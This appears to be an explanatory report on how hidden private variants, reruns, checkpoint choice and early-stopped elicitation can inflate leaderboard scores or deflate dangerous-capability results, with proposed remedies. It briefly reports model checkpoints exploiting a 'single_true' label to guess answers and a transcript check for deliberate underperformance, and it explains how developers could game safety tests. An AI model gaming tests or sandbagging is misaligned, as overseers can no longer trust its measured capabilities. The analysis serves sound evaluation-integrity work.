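On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports players. If model A's score is *d* points above model B's, then, ignoring ties,

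P(A wins) = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A model with a 50-point lead over another wins 57% of their contests. Small leads matter because the top models are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the leading model won 58% of its contests with the model in 20th place. That corresponds to a gap of 56 points.

Each score also contains random error, because a model gets a limited number of votes. The standard error is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

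### Meta's 27 private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find private tests, which the public records leave out, the researchers sampled about 150 contests a day between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard and Amazon had 7.

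These counts are approximate, since a model can misidentify its developer. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies. The researchers could not see the private variants' scores, so they could count Meta's 27 variants but not measure how much Meta gained from testing them.

Arena listed only publicly available models, so a company could test many variants, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants raised the expected score by about 50 points, almost as much as the gap between first and 20th place.

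Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The identical copies differed only by chance, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With errors of that size, publishing the better of two identical copies raises the expected score by about 6 points.

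### Lucky scores and better models

The variant with the highest score may be better than the others, or it may have been lucky. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the luck, which it applies to AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best:

average luck = (1 − *h*) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and *h* is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. The factor κ is the average highest value among several draws from a standard normal distribution, one per variant. For 20 variants, κ is 1.87.

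The next table applies the formula to the best of 20 variants on Arena. The 20-point spread in true quality is an illustrative figure from an appendix by Singh and colleagues.

| Spread in the variants' true quality | Votes per variant | Average gain in measured score | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copies) | 3,000 | 11.8 | 0 | 11.8 |
| 20 points | 3,000 | 39.2 | 35.6 | 3.6 |
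| 20 points | 300 | 52.9 | 26.4 | 26.5 |

If the variants really differ by this much, over 90% of the gain is real when each variant gets 3,000 votes, but half of it is luck when each gets only 300.

A fresh test of the chosen variant separates the two. Luck does not carry over to new votes, so the score should fall by 3.6 points on average in the second row and by the full 11.8 points in the first. But the company has to accept the new result, because if it can go back and try another variant, it is selecting on luck again.

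A fresh test on the same leaderboard cannot show that the variant is better at other tasks. Private testing also gives a company more of the questions that Arena's visitors ask, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained one model without Arena data and another with 70% Arena data. On a set of Arena questions, the first model won 23.5% of its contests against one of Meta's models, and the second won 49.9%. On a general exam covering 57 subjects, the first scored 66.5% and the second 65.9%. Arena's operators objected that an AI judge had decided the contests instead of human voters.

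### The operators' reply and the new rules

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also rejected a claim that the gain could exceed 100 points, because the simulated figure depended on a spread in quality that the researchers had chosen. *The Leaderboard Illusion* still gives about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary, although its main text gives 50 points for 20.

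The estimates of 11 and 50 points measure different things. The operators' estimate includes only luck, while the simulation's also includes the benefit of finding a better variant. The operators see that benefit as a purpose of the leaderboard, and it is hard to object to if the company releases the variant it tested.

How fast the gain from luck shrinks depends on whether Arena keeps the private votes. If it adds 2,000 new votes to 3,000 private ones, 60% of the gain remains, or about 7 of the 11.8 points in the table's first row. If it drops the private votes, the gain disappears at once. Hays and colleagues likewise conclude that companies cannot benefit from lucky private scores if the public ranking uses only new data.

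The two sides also disagreed about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory testing private models, and suspected that only some developers knew they could. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit private variants, as long as LMArena had capacity.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on April 30, 2026, contain neither measure. Companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately, but if a company releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in. If a company shows a model on Arena shortly before its general release,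 the released version must be identical to the one shown, or Arena removes the model until it can be retested. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

Under the rules, a company can withdraw an unreleased model at any time, but once Arena starts testing a public model, the company cannot halt the test or prevent Arena from publishing the score.

### Extra chances in public

A company can also gain by openly entering near-copies of a model, because it benefits most from its highest-ranked entry. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, Hays and colleagues found that one extra copy moved some models up seven places or more. The benefit was larger in categories with fewer votes per pair of models.

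One proposed remedy is to make each company rank its own models in advance. Arena would then lower a model's score to match that of any lower-scoring model the company had ranked above it. Suppose a company enters two identical copies, which score 1052 and 1069. If it ranked the 1069 copy first, both scores stay the same. If it ranked the 1052 copy first, both get 1052. The company's best score is always that of the copy it ranked first, so on average it gains almost nothing from the extra entry. A company might still misreport its ranking to protect a model that competes in a special category, such as models with freely downloadable weights.

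### Variants that share their luck

Different people vote on each Arena variant, so even identical copies can get different scores by chance. Many other leaderboards use the same fixed questions for every model. Two copies that gave identical answers to those questions would get the same score, so submitting the second would not raise the chance of a lucky result. The gain from choosing the best variant therefore depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated.

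Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, work out how large a lead over a competitor luck alone could produce. They take the case most favorable to luck, in which all *k* of the company's variants are exactly as good as the competitor. Each variant's lead is then the sum of a random part *G*, which all the variants share, and a random part of its own. If the company publishes the best variant,

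P(lead > *m*) = average over *G* of [1 − Φ((*m* − *G*)/√(1 − ρ))^*k*]

Scores in the formula are in units of standard errors. ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For a given *G*, the Φ term is the chance that one variant's lead stays below *m*, and the bracket is the chance that at least one of the *k* leads exceeds *m*, as in the earlier calculations for hidden runs.

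The next table shows the results for 27 variants, assuming that each has a correlation of 0.5 with the competitor. The last column shows the lead needed to keep the chance of a false claim at 5%, measured in standard errors of the lead. A company that tested only one variant would need a lead of 1.64 standard errors.

| Correlation between variants | Number of independent variants with the same effect | Lead needed |
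|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 5 | 2.31 |
| 0.71 | 9 | 2.54 |
| 0.56 | 14 | 2.68 |
| 0.42 | 19 | 2.77 |

This discount does not apply to Meta's 27 variants. Yang and Chen found correlations close to zero between the Arena scores of models from the same company.

### Reading the curve of tolerable variants

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tested or how similar they were. Yang and Chen therefore take a published lead and plot the largest number of hidden variants at which the claim would still hold, for each possible correlation between the variants.

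One example is the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six fixed benchmarks. It led its nearest rival from another developer by 2.61 standard errors. After allowing for uncertainty in their other estimates, Yang and Chen found these limits:

| Lowest correlation between any two variants | Hidden variants the claim can tolerate |
|---|---|
| 0.42 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 8 |
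| 0.71 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 30 |

A reader who believes every pair of variants has a correlation of at least 0.56 can accept the claim if the company tested eight or fewer variants. With 27 variants, the reader would have to believe every correlation was at least 0.85. The curve is based on the lowest correlation between any two variants because one unusual variant gives the company another real chance at a lucky score, even if the others are nearly identical. It is not an estimate of how many variants the company tested.

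The correlation between variants is hard to guess. Yang and Chen trained five variants of one model and tested them on 14,042 general knowledge questions and 1,319 math problems. The typical correlation between two variants was 0.89 across all the questions, but only 0.46 for the average of the two test scores. The average gives both tests equal weight, so the smaller math test, on which the variants differed more, accounted for 91% of the random error. When they also treated the selection of subjects in the knowledge test as random, the correlation rose to 0.92.

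The curve also assumes that the company chose all its variants before seeing any scores. The guarantee does not cover a company that uses each result to design the next variant.

### Ranks too close to call

Yang and Chen checked 394 claims on the same leaderboard that a model was better than the next-ranked model from a different developer. For 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even without hidden testing. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Hidden testing could therefore change the verdict on only three claims. With 27 hidden variants and a correlation of 0.56, none of the three remained significant under the formula, but one did under a cruder correction that needs no assumption about correlation.

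Adjacent models in a ranking of almost 400 are bound to have similar scores, so despite this result, the scores may still distinguish a top model from an average one.

Even without private testing, the top model's score tends to benefit from luck, because it is the highest of many scores. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which 173 models had scores. The two models tied for first place scored 79.2%, an estimated 0.9 percentage points too high. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

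They checked their method with a version of the fresh test, ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The winner's original score was off by 2.4 points on average, and their correction reduced this error to 0.7 points.

### Which findings apply to safety tests

A developer that reports the best of several safety results benefits from luck in the same way, even when the best result is the lowest score. A fresh test of the chosen version would again remove that advantage. Some of the gain may be real if the developer chose among different versions, and the public benefits as long as the developer releases the version it tested. The gain is entirely luck if the developer reran the test on a single model.

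The number of points or places gained on Arena does not carry over to safety tests. A few lucky points can lift a model past several closely ranked rivals, but when a test has a fixed capability threshold, the same luck matters only if the model's true score is near that threshold. The 391 unsupported claims are also weak evidence about safety tests, because two models can be too close to rank while both are clearly on the safe side of the threshold. Arena also keeps receiving new votes after a release, whereas somebody has to arrange and pay for a second safety test.

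Safety tests often use AI models as judges, so a developer can also exploit the choice of judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used three judges to rate 141 answers to questions from AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether models give harmful responses. Differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall result, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 17%. Adding more questions does not correct for a lenient judge, and a fresh test with the same judge would repeat the advantage, so a retest needs different judges as well as new answers. Messing estimated that using three judges and three wordings of the instructions, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost.

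## Checkpoints, reruns and stopping in dangerous-capability assessments

To decide whether a new AI model has reached a capability threshold, a developer describes the ability it is worried about, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. It chooses tests of related skills, sets a score on each that would cause concern, and runs the tests on one or more versions of the model. Experts may also try to get dangerous help from the model. Staff then weigh the results and decide which safeguards the model needs.

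The last step takes considerable judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products built on the same model. In tests related to new kinds of biological weapons, the model did better than three quarters of human participants at designing RNA sequences, exceeding one of Anthropic's benchmarks. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, largely because experts who worked with it found that it had few original ideas and poor strategic judgment. Some developers also set an early-warning level below the threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a model that reached neither of two cyberattack thresholds but crossed the early-warning level for one of them.

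During a dangerous-capability assessment, the developer decides which checkpoint to test, how often to run each test, how to combine the scores, how much elicitation to do, and whether to test again after changing the model. It may have good reasons for each decision, but a developer that wanted a low score could use any of these decisions to get one.

### A test of 40 tasks

Suppose a dangerous model solves half of all tasks of a certain kind. The developer tests it on 40 of them and counts 15 or fewer solved as safely below the threshold. The chance that the model passes by luck is

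P(15 or fewer solved) = [C(40, 0) + C(40, 1) + … + C(40, 15)] / 2⁴⁰ = 7.7%

where C(40, *i*) is the number of ways to choose the *i* tasks it solves. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the model passes with probability 1 − (1 − 0.077)⁵ = 33%. With ten runs, it passes with probability 55%.

These figures assume the runs are independent, but runs on the same 40 tasks are correlated, like the scores of similar variants on a leaderboard. Suppose the model always solves a quarter of tasks, never solves another quarter, and solves each of the rest on half of its attempts. It still solves half of all tasks on average, so a single run still passes 7.7% of the time, but rerunning helps the developer less.

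| Runs, with only the lowest score reported | Independent runs | Half of the tasks vary between runs | Every run gives the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 33% | 24% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 55% | 34% | 7.7% |

Hidden reruns can change what an approver should conclude from a pass. Suppose half of models are dangerous in this way and the other half are safe and solve only a quarter of the tasks. A safe model passes a single run 97% of the time, so after one honest run the approver can be 93% sure that a passing model is safe. If the developer reported the lowest score from five independent runs, the approver should be only 75% sure, which is the break-even belief in the running example. With ten runs, the figure falls to 64%. A rerun costs so little that the expense would hardly deter a developer.

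The choice of model version or elicitation method can matter even more than the number of runs. An early checkpoint that solves 40% of the tasks passes a single run 44% of the time. If the developer tests the final version but prompts it so badly that it solves only 35%, the model passes about 69% of the time. Repeating either test honestly would not reveal the problem, because the low scores are not due to luck.

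### Scoring rules that count the highest result

A developer can combine several runs in ways that make a lucky pass less likely. When half of the tasks vary between runs, a dangerous model passes 24% of the time if the lowest of five scores counts, about 2% if the average counts, and about 0.4% if the highest counts.

Another rule counts a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of several attempts. With five attempts per task, the dangerous model in this case would solve about 29 of the 40 tasks. However, the cutoff has to suit the rule. A weaker model that has a one-in-five chance of solving each task on each attempt would average 8 tasks in a single run but about 27 with five attempts per task, so a cutoff of 15 would make it look dangerous.

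When the highest result counts, an extra run can make the model look more dangerous but never less, so a developer that wanted to pass would run the test as few times as possible. The rule therefore needs to set a minimum number of runs, or a maximum if the lowest result counts instead.

Developers use different scoring rules even for the same test. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 100%, under a rule that gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts takes complete control. Anthropic also made five attempts per flaw but reported the average result, which for Mythos 5.1 was 11.8 of the 16 steps the test measures. Astra may well be better at this, but we can't tell by how much from these two figures.

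Irregular, an outside security company, scored Astra on ten long cyberattack exercises. The model solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The first figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying until something works, and the second to one who gets a single chance.

In Anthropic's RNA test, the choice of rule affected whether Mythos 5.1 crossed a benchmark. One of its eight attempts predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than the best human participant did. Anthropic's higher benchmark requires the *average* attempt to beat the best human, so that one attempt was not enough to cross it.

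### Which version gets tested

A model changes during training, so a test of one checkpoint may be weak evidence about another. Anthropic tests several checkpoints and bases its decision on the version it plans to release and on the trend leading up to it. With several results, a sudden drop in the last version's score would stand out.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 is less clear about which version produced which score. Anthropic writes in the summary that it ran all the evaluations on the final version. Later it explains that several scores, and most of the experts' work, came from an earlier "helpful-only" version trained without the usual refusals. The earlier version was useful because the normal one refused many of the biology tasks, and a tester who counts only correct answers can't tell a refusal from a lack of ability.

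OpenAI let SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, test a pre-release checkpoint of Astra and a helpful-only checkpoint. The pre-release checkpoint answered 57.8% of questions correctly on a virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) states that outside evaluators received "an early version of the checkpoint". Neither description lets a reader work out how much the model changed before release.

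Removing a model's refusals does not always raise its score, since the extra training can damage other abilities. Astra scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, while its helpful-only version scored 0.35. OpenAI reported the higher figure in its results table, and both were below its provisional threshold of 0.60. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version sometimes still refused or did worse on biology tasks, and it suspects that this made the model's weaknesses look greater to the experts. It says this modestly reduces its confidence in the assessment. Testing both versions and counting the higher score avoids guessing which one is more capable.

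A developer must also decide which changes to a model are large enough to require new tests. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release but may skip its most expensive studies for models that don't advance the frontier. In 2025 a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish its fuller safety reports "once per model family". An AI governance expert worried that Google might therefore stop reporting separate results for versions adapted to coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

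Google promises in its *Frontier Safety Framework* to look for dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life, which would include changes after release. Outsiders would still need published results to know whether Google had tested a particular version.

### When elicitation stops

Elicitation has no natural end, because a tester can always try another prompt or tool or give the model more time. If the developer stops as soon as it gets a reassuring score, it may never find the method that would have produced a worrying one. A safer rule is to continue until several new methods in a row have failed to raise the score, or until the testers have put in as much effort as a capable attacker could.

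Extra effort by testers can raise a model's score considerably. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a made-up example of how to report this. A model scores 47.3% in the standard setup, 52.6% with extra software to help it work through the task, and 63.7% when it also has more time and the best of five attempts counts. If the threshold were 60%, a tester who stopped after the second setup would report that the model was below it.

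Anthropic varied its effort in a similar way. In the RNA test, Mythos 5.1 normally had two hours and a million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. In a second version, it had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight reports from an earlier model's attempts, and it did better on every measure. Anthropic also tried a version of the ExploitBench test in which the software prompted the model to keep going whenever it gave up early.

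OpenAI continued one test even after a result that suggested danger. It asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser, with up to 64 copies of the model working as assistants. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that this build of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. They asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. If the test had stopped after the first success, people could still have argued that the official release was safe.

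Refusals can also hide ability if the tester doesn't correct for them. Astra scored 48.4% on OpenAI's test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. Both scores were above the 36.4% threshold, but if the threshold had been 55%, only the adjusted score would have exceeded it.

The blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* by thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of a check for models that underperform on purpose. Anthropic used an AI model to search 1,000 random transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for refusals or deliberate failure. The transcripts came from two partly trained versions, the final version, and a helpful-only version. Such a check is more likely to catch deliberate underperformance if the transcript mentions the plan.

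### What outside evaluators can check

An outside evaluator could rerun the developer's tests to check the scores, but this takes time. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only about a week. The UK government's AI Security Institute was among the evaluators of Sonnet 4.5.

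Other evaluators have had somewhat longer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. It had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. METR ran a few tests of that model's ability to do AI research, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR stated that it was not checking whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its agreement that the model probably could not fully automate AI research is useful, but it is not an independent repeat of Anthropic's tests.

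Charnock and colleagues explain that short access favors a low estimate of danger because evaluators with less than three weeks usually can't build new tests, improve their elicitation or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. But during longer access the developer may keep changing the model, so an evaluator that starts 20 business days before the release may test a version that differs substantially from the released one. One solution would be to do most of the work on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the final version.

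Continued access to one fixed version of a model would let other researchers repeat a published test. Charnock and colleagues say this would prevent developers from reporting only the runs they like.

It also helps to know who the evaluators are. thezvi complained that Google did not name the outside institutions that tested Gemini 3, so readers could not judge their quality or ask them to confirm Google's account.

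### Has a developer picked runs in order to pass?

The test results described above do not show any developer rerunning a dangerous-capability test until it got a low score, or hiding the higher scores. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues mentioned the private testing of leaderboard variants and said similar problems might occur in safety testing in the future.

The published results would not necessarily reveal that a developer had repeated a test and reported only some of the runs. Anthropic states that it made eight attempts per model on its RNA test and shows the spread of the scores. But a developer that made 20 attempts and picked eight could publish the same description. A reader would need a log of every run, including those on earlier checkpoints, with the settings and the reason for discarding any result. Without that log, nobody outside the company can tell whether a low score came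 from the first run or the tenth, or how many elicitation methods the developer tried before it stopped.

Developers can also choose which tests to rely on. OpenAI retired two biology tests and introduced three new ones, and it says it was already working on replacements before testing Astra. It published the results of all five, and Astra was below the threshold on each, so the change did not affect the outcome. Looking through transcripts had also revealed a flaw in one of the old tests. Models were not supposed to know that each question had only one correct answer, but some interim checkpoints worked this out from a label containing the phrase "single_true".

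Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. These tests can no longer show that a model is below the threshold. Dropping them is reasonable, but it removes results that would have pointed toward danger and leaves more of the decision to staff. Anthropic relied mainly on its researchers' experience working with the model, and the model did not seem close to replacing them.

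In another case, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and used simulated people instead of real ones. Those objections are sensible, but they apply just as much to a low score. To avoid suspicion of bias, a developer could decide before the test which flaws would lead it to disregard a result.

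### Developers that assumed the worst

Some developers have treated a model as having reached a threshold when the evidence left room for doubt. The applicant in the earlier models would never do this, because it always prefers approval with fewer conditions. OpenAI chose to treat GPT-5 thinking, released in August 2025, as having "High" capability in biology as a precaution. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 can significantly help people make known biological weapons, but it applies the safeguards for models that can. It also restricted access to some biology research capabilities, although it had concluded that the model was below the next threshold.

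These decisions are less burdensome than they might seem, because the companies could reuse safeguards across several models. Anthropic writes that once the necessary safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. In the earlier models of approval, this corresponds to an applicant that gains little from a favorable result and so has little reason to rerun a test or cut elicitation short.

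The temptation should be strongest when a result would require new safeguards or delay a release, which makes Astra a more informative case. OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Before release, OpenAI encrypted the model's checkpoints, monitored its work, and paused internal projects that did not meet the new requirements. A company that cared only about avoiding such restrictions could have stopped testing earlier or argued that the browser result was inconclusive.

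Astra's case still doesn't show that OpenAI would act the same way every time. The finding didn't prevent OpenAI from releasing the model to the public with stronger safeguards, and a reputation for advanced capabilities can attract customers. Developers may also worry about lawsuits, their employees' opinions or the harm itself. Their behavior so far fits an applicant with mixed motives better than one that only wants to pass.

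### What the rules require

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts, comes closest to covering these choices. Its 28 criteria apply to reports of tests for dangerous chemical and biological abilities. A developer must state which versions of its model it tested and whether any was identical to the released one. If none was, the developer must also estimate how their abilities differ from the released model's to get full credit. Developers must also state what score would count as evidence for or against the dangerous ability, and whether they chose that score before or after running the test.

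McCaslin and colleagues expect that the average and highest scores will usually be the most informative. STREAM also asks for a measure of uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs included in the reported statistics. A developer that left out five runs might satisfy this wording by giving the number it kept. STREAM could close this gap by asking developers to count every run they started.

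The standard covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could run a badly designed test and still meet every criterion, as long as it described the test in enough detail for a reader to notice the flaws.

The EU's Code is more specific about how long outside evaluators should have access than about what kind of access they should have. It says access should be "appropriate", but Charnock and colleagues say it does not define this in practical terms. They suggest three levels, ranging from asking the model questions to examining and modifying its inner workings. The Code binds only companies that sign it, although other developers must still show they comply with the EU AI Act.

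California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require each developer of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer that promised to run each test five times on the released version would have to do so, while one that promised only "appropriate" testing would have much more freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its plan, though what counts as a violation is unclear.

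Companies therefore have some reason to keep their promises vague. The same study scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

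Both state laws also cover internal use of models, which usually begins before public release. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. If a developer tested only the release version, its staff could already have worked with a dangerous model for weeks. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

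In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. These evaluators could observe reruns and discarded checkpoints directly if the law gave them access to the records. Amodei also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would leave more time to test a fixed version.

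### Who has to prove what

A rule also has to specify what happens when the evidence is weak. If the null hypothesis is that the model is safe, the developer can go ahead unless a test shows danger. If the null hypothesis is that the model has the dangerous capability, the burden of proof is on the developer, who must produce evidence against it.

The next table compares them, using the safe model that solves a quarter of the tasks and the dangerous one that solves half. In each case, the chance of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis is limited to 5%.

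| Null hypothesis | Number of tasks | Score that lets the developer go ahead | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is safe | 40 | 15 or fewer | 7.7% | 97% |
| The model is safe | 10 | 5 or fewer | 62% | 98% |
| The model is dangerous | 40 | 14 or fewer | 4.0% | 95% |
| The model is dangerous | 10 | 1 or fewer | 1.1% | 24% |

Whether the approver presumes that a model is safe or dangerous makes little difference with 40 tasks, but with only ten it changes the developer's incentives. If the approver presumes safety, a short test lets most dangerous models through, so a developer that wants to pass should test as little as possible. If the approver presumes danger, a short test stops three quarters of safe models, so a developer with a safe model has good reason to pay for a longer one. The adaptive audits described earlier test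 both kinds of null hypothesis and allow for an inconclusive result.

Presuming danger does not protect the approver from hidden reruns or poor elicitation. With a cutoff of 14 out of 40, reporting only the lowest score from five independent runs would raise the share of dangerous models that pass from 4% to 19%. If the approver knew about all five runs, it could bring the rate back to about 4% by lowering the cutoff to 12. It could not make a similar correction for elicitation that stopped too soon, because a model that could solve half of the tasks with better prompts would still look safe in every run.
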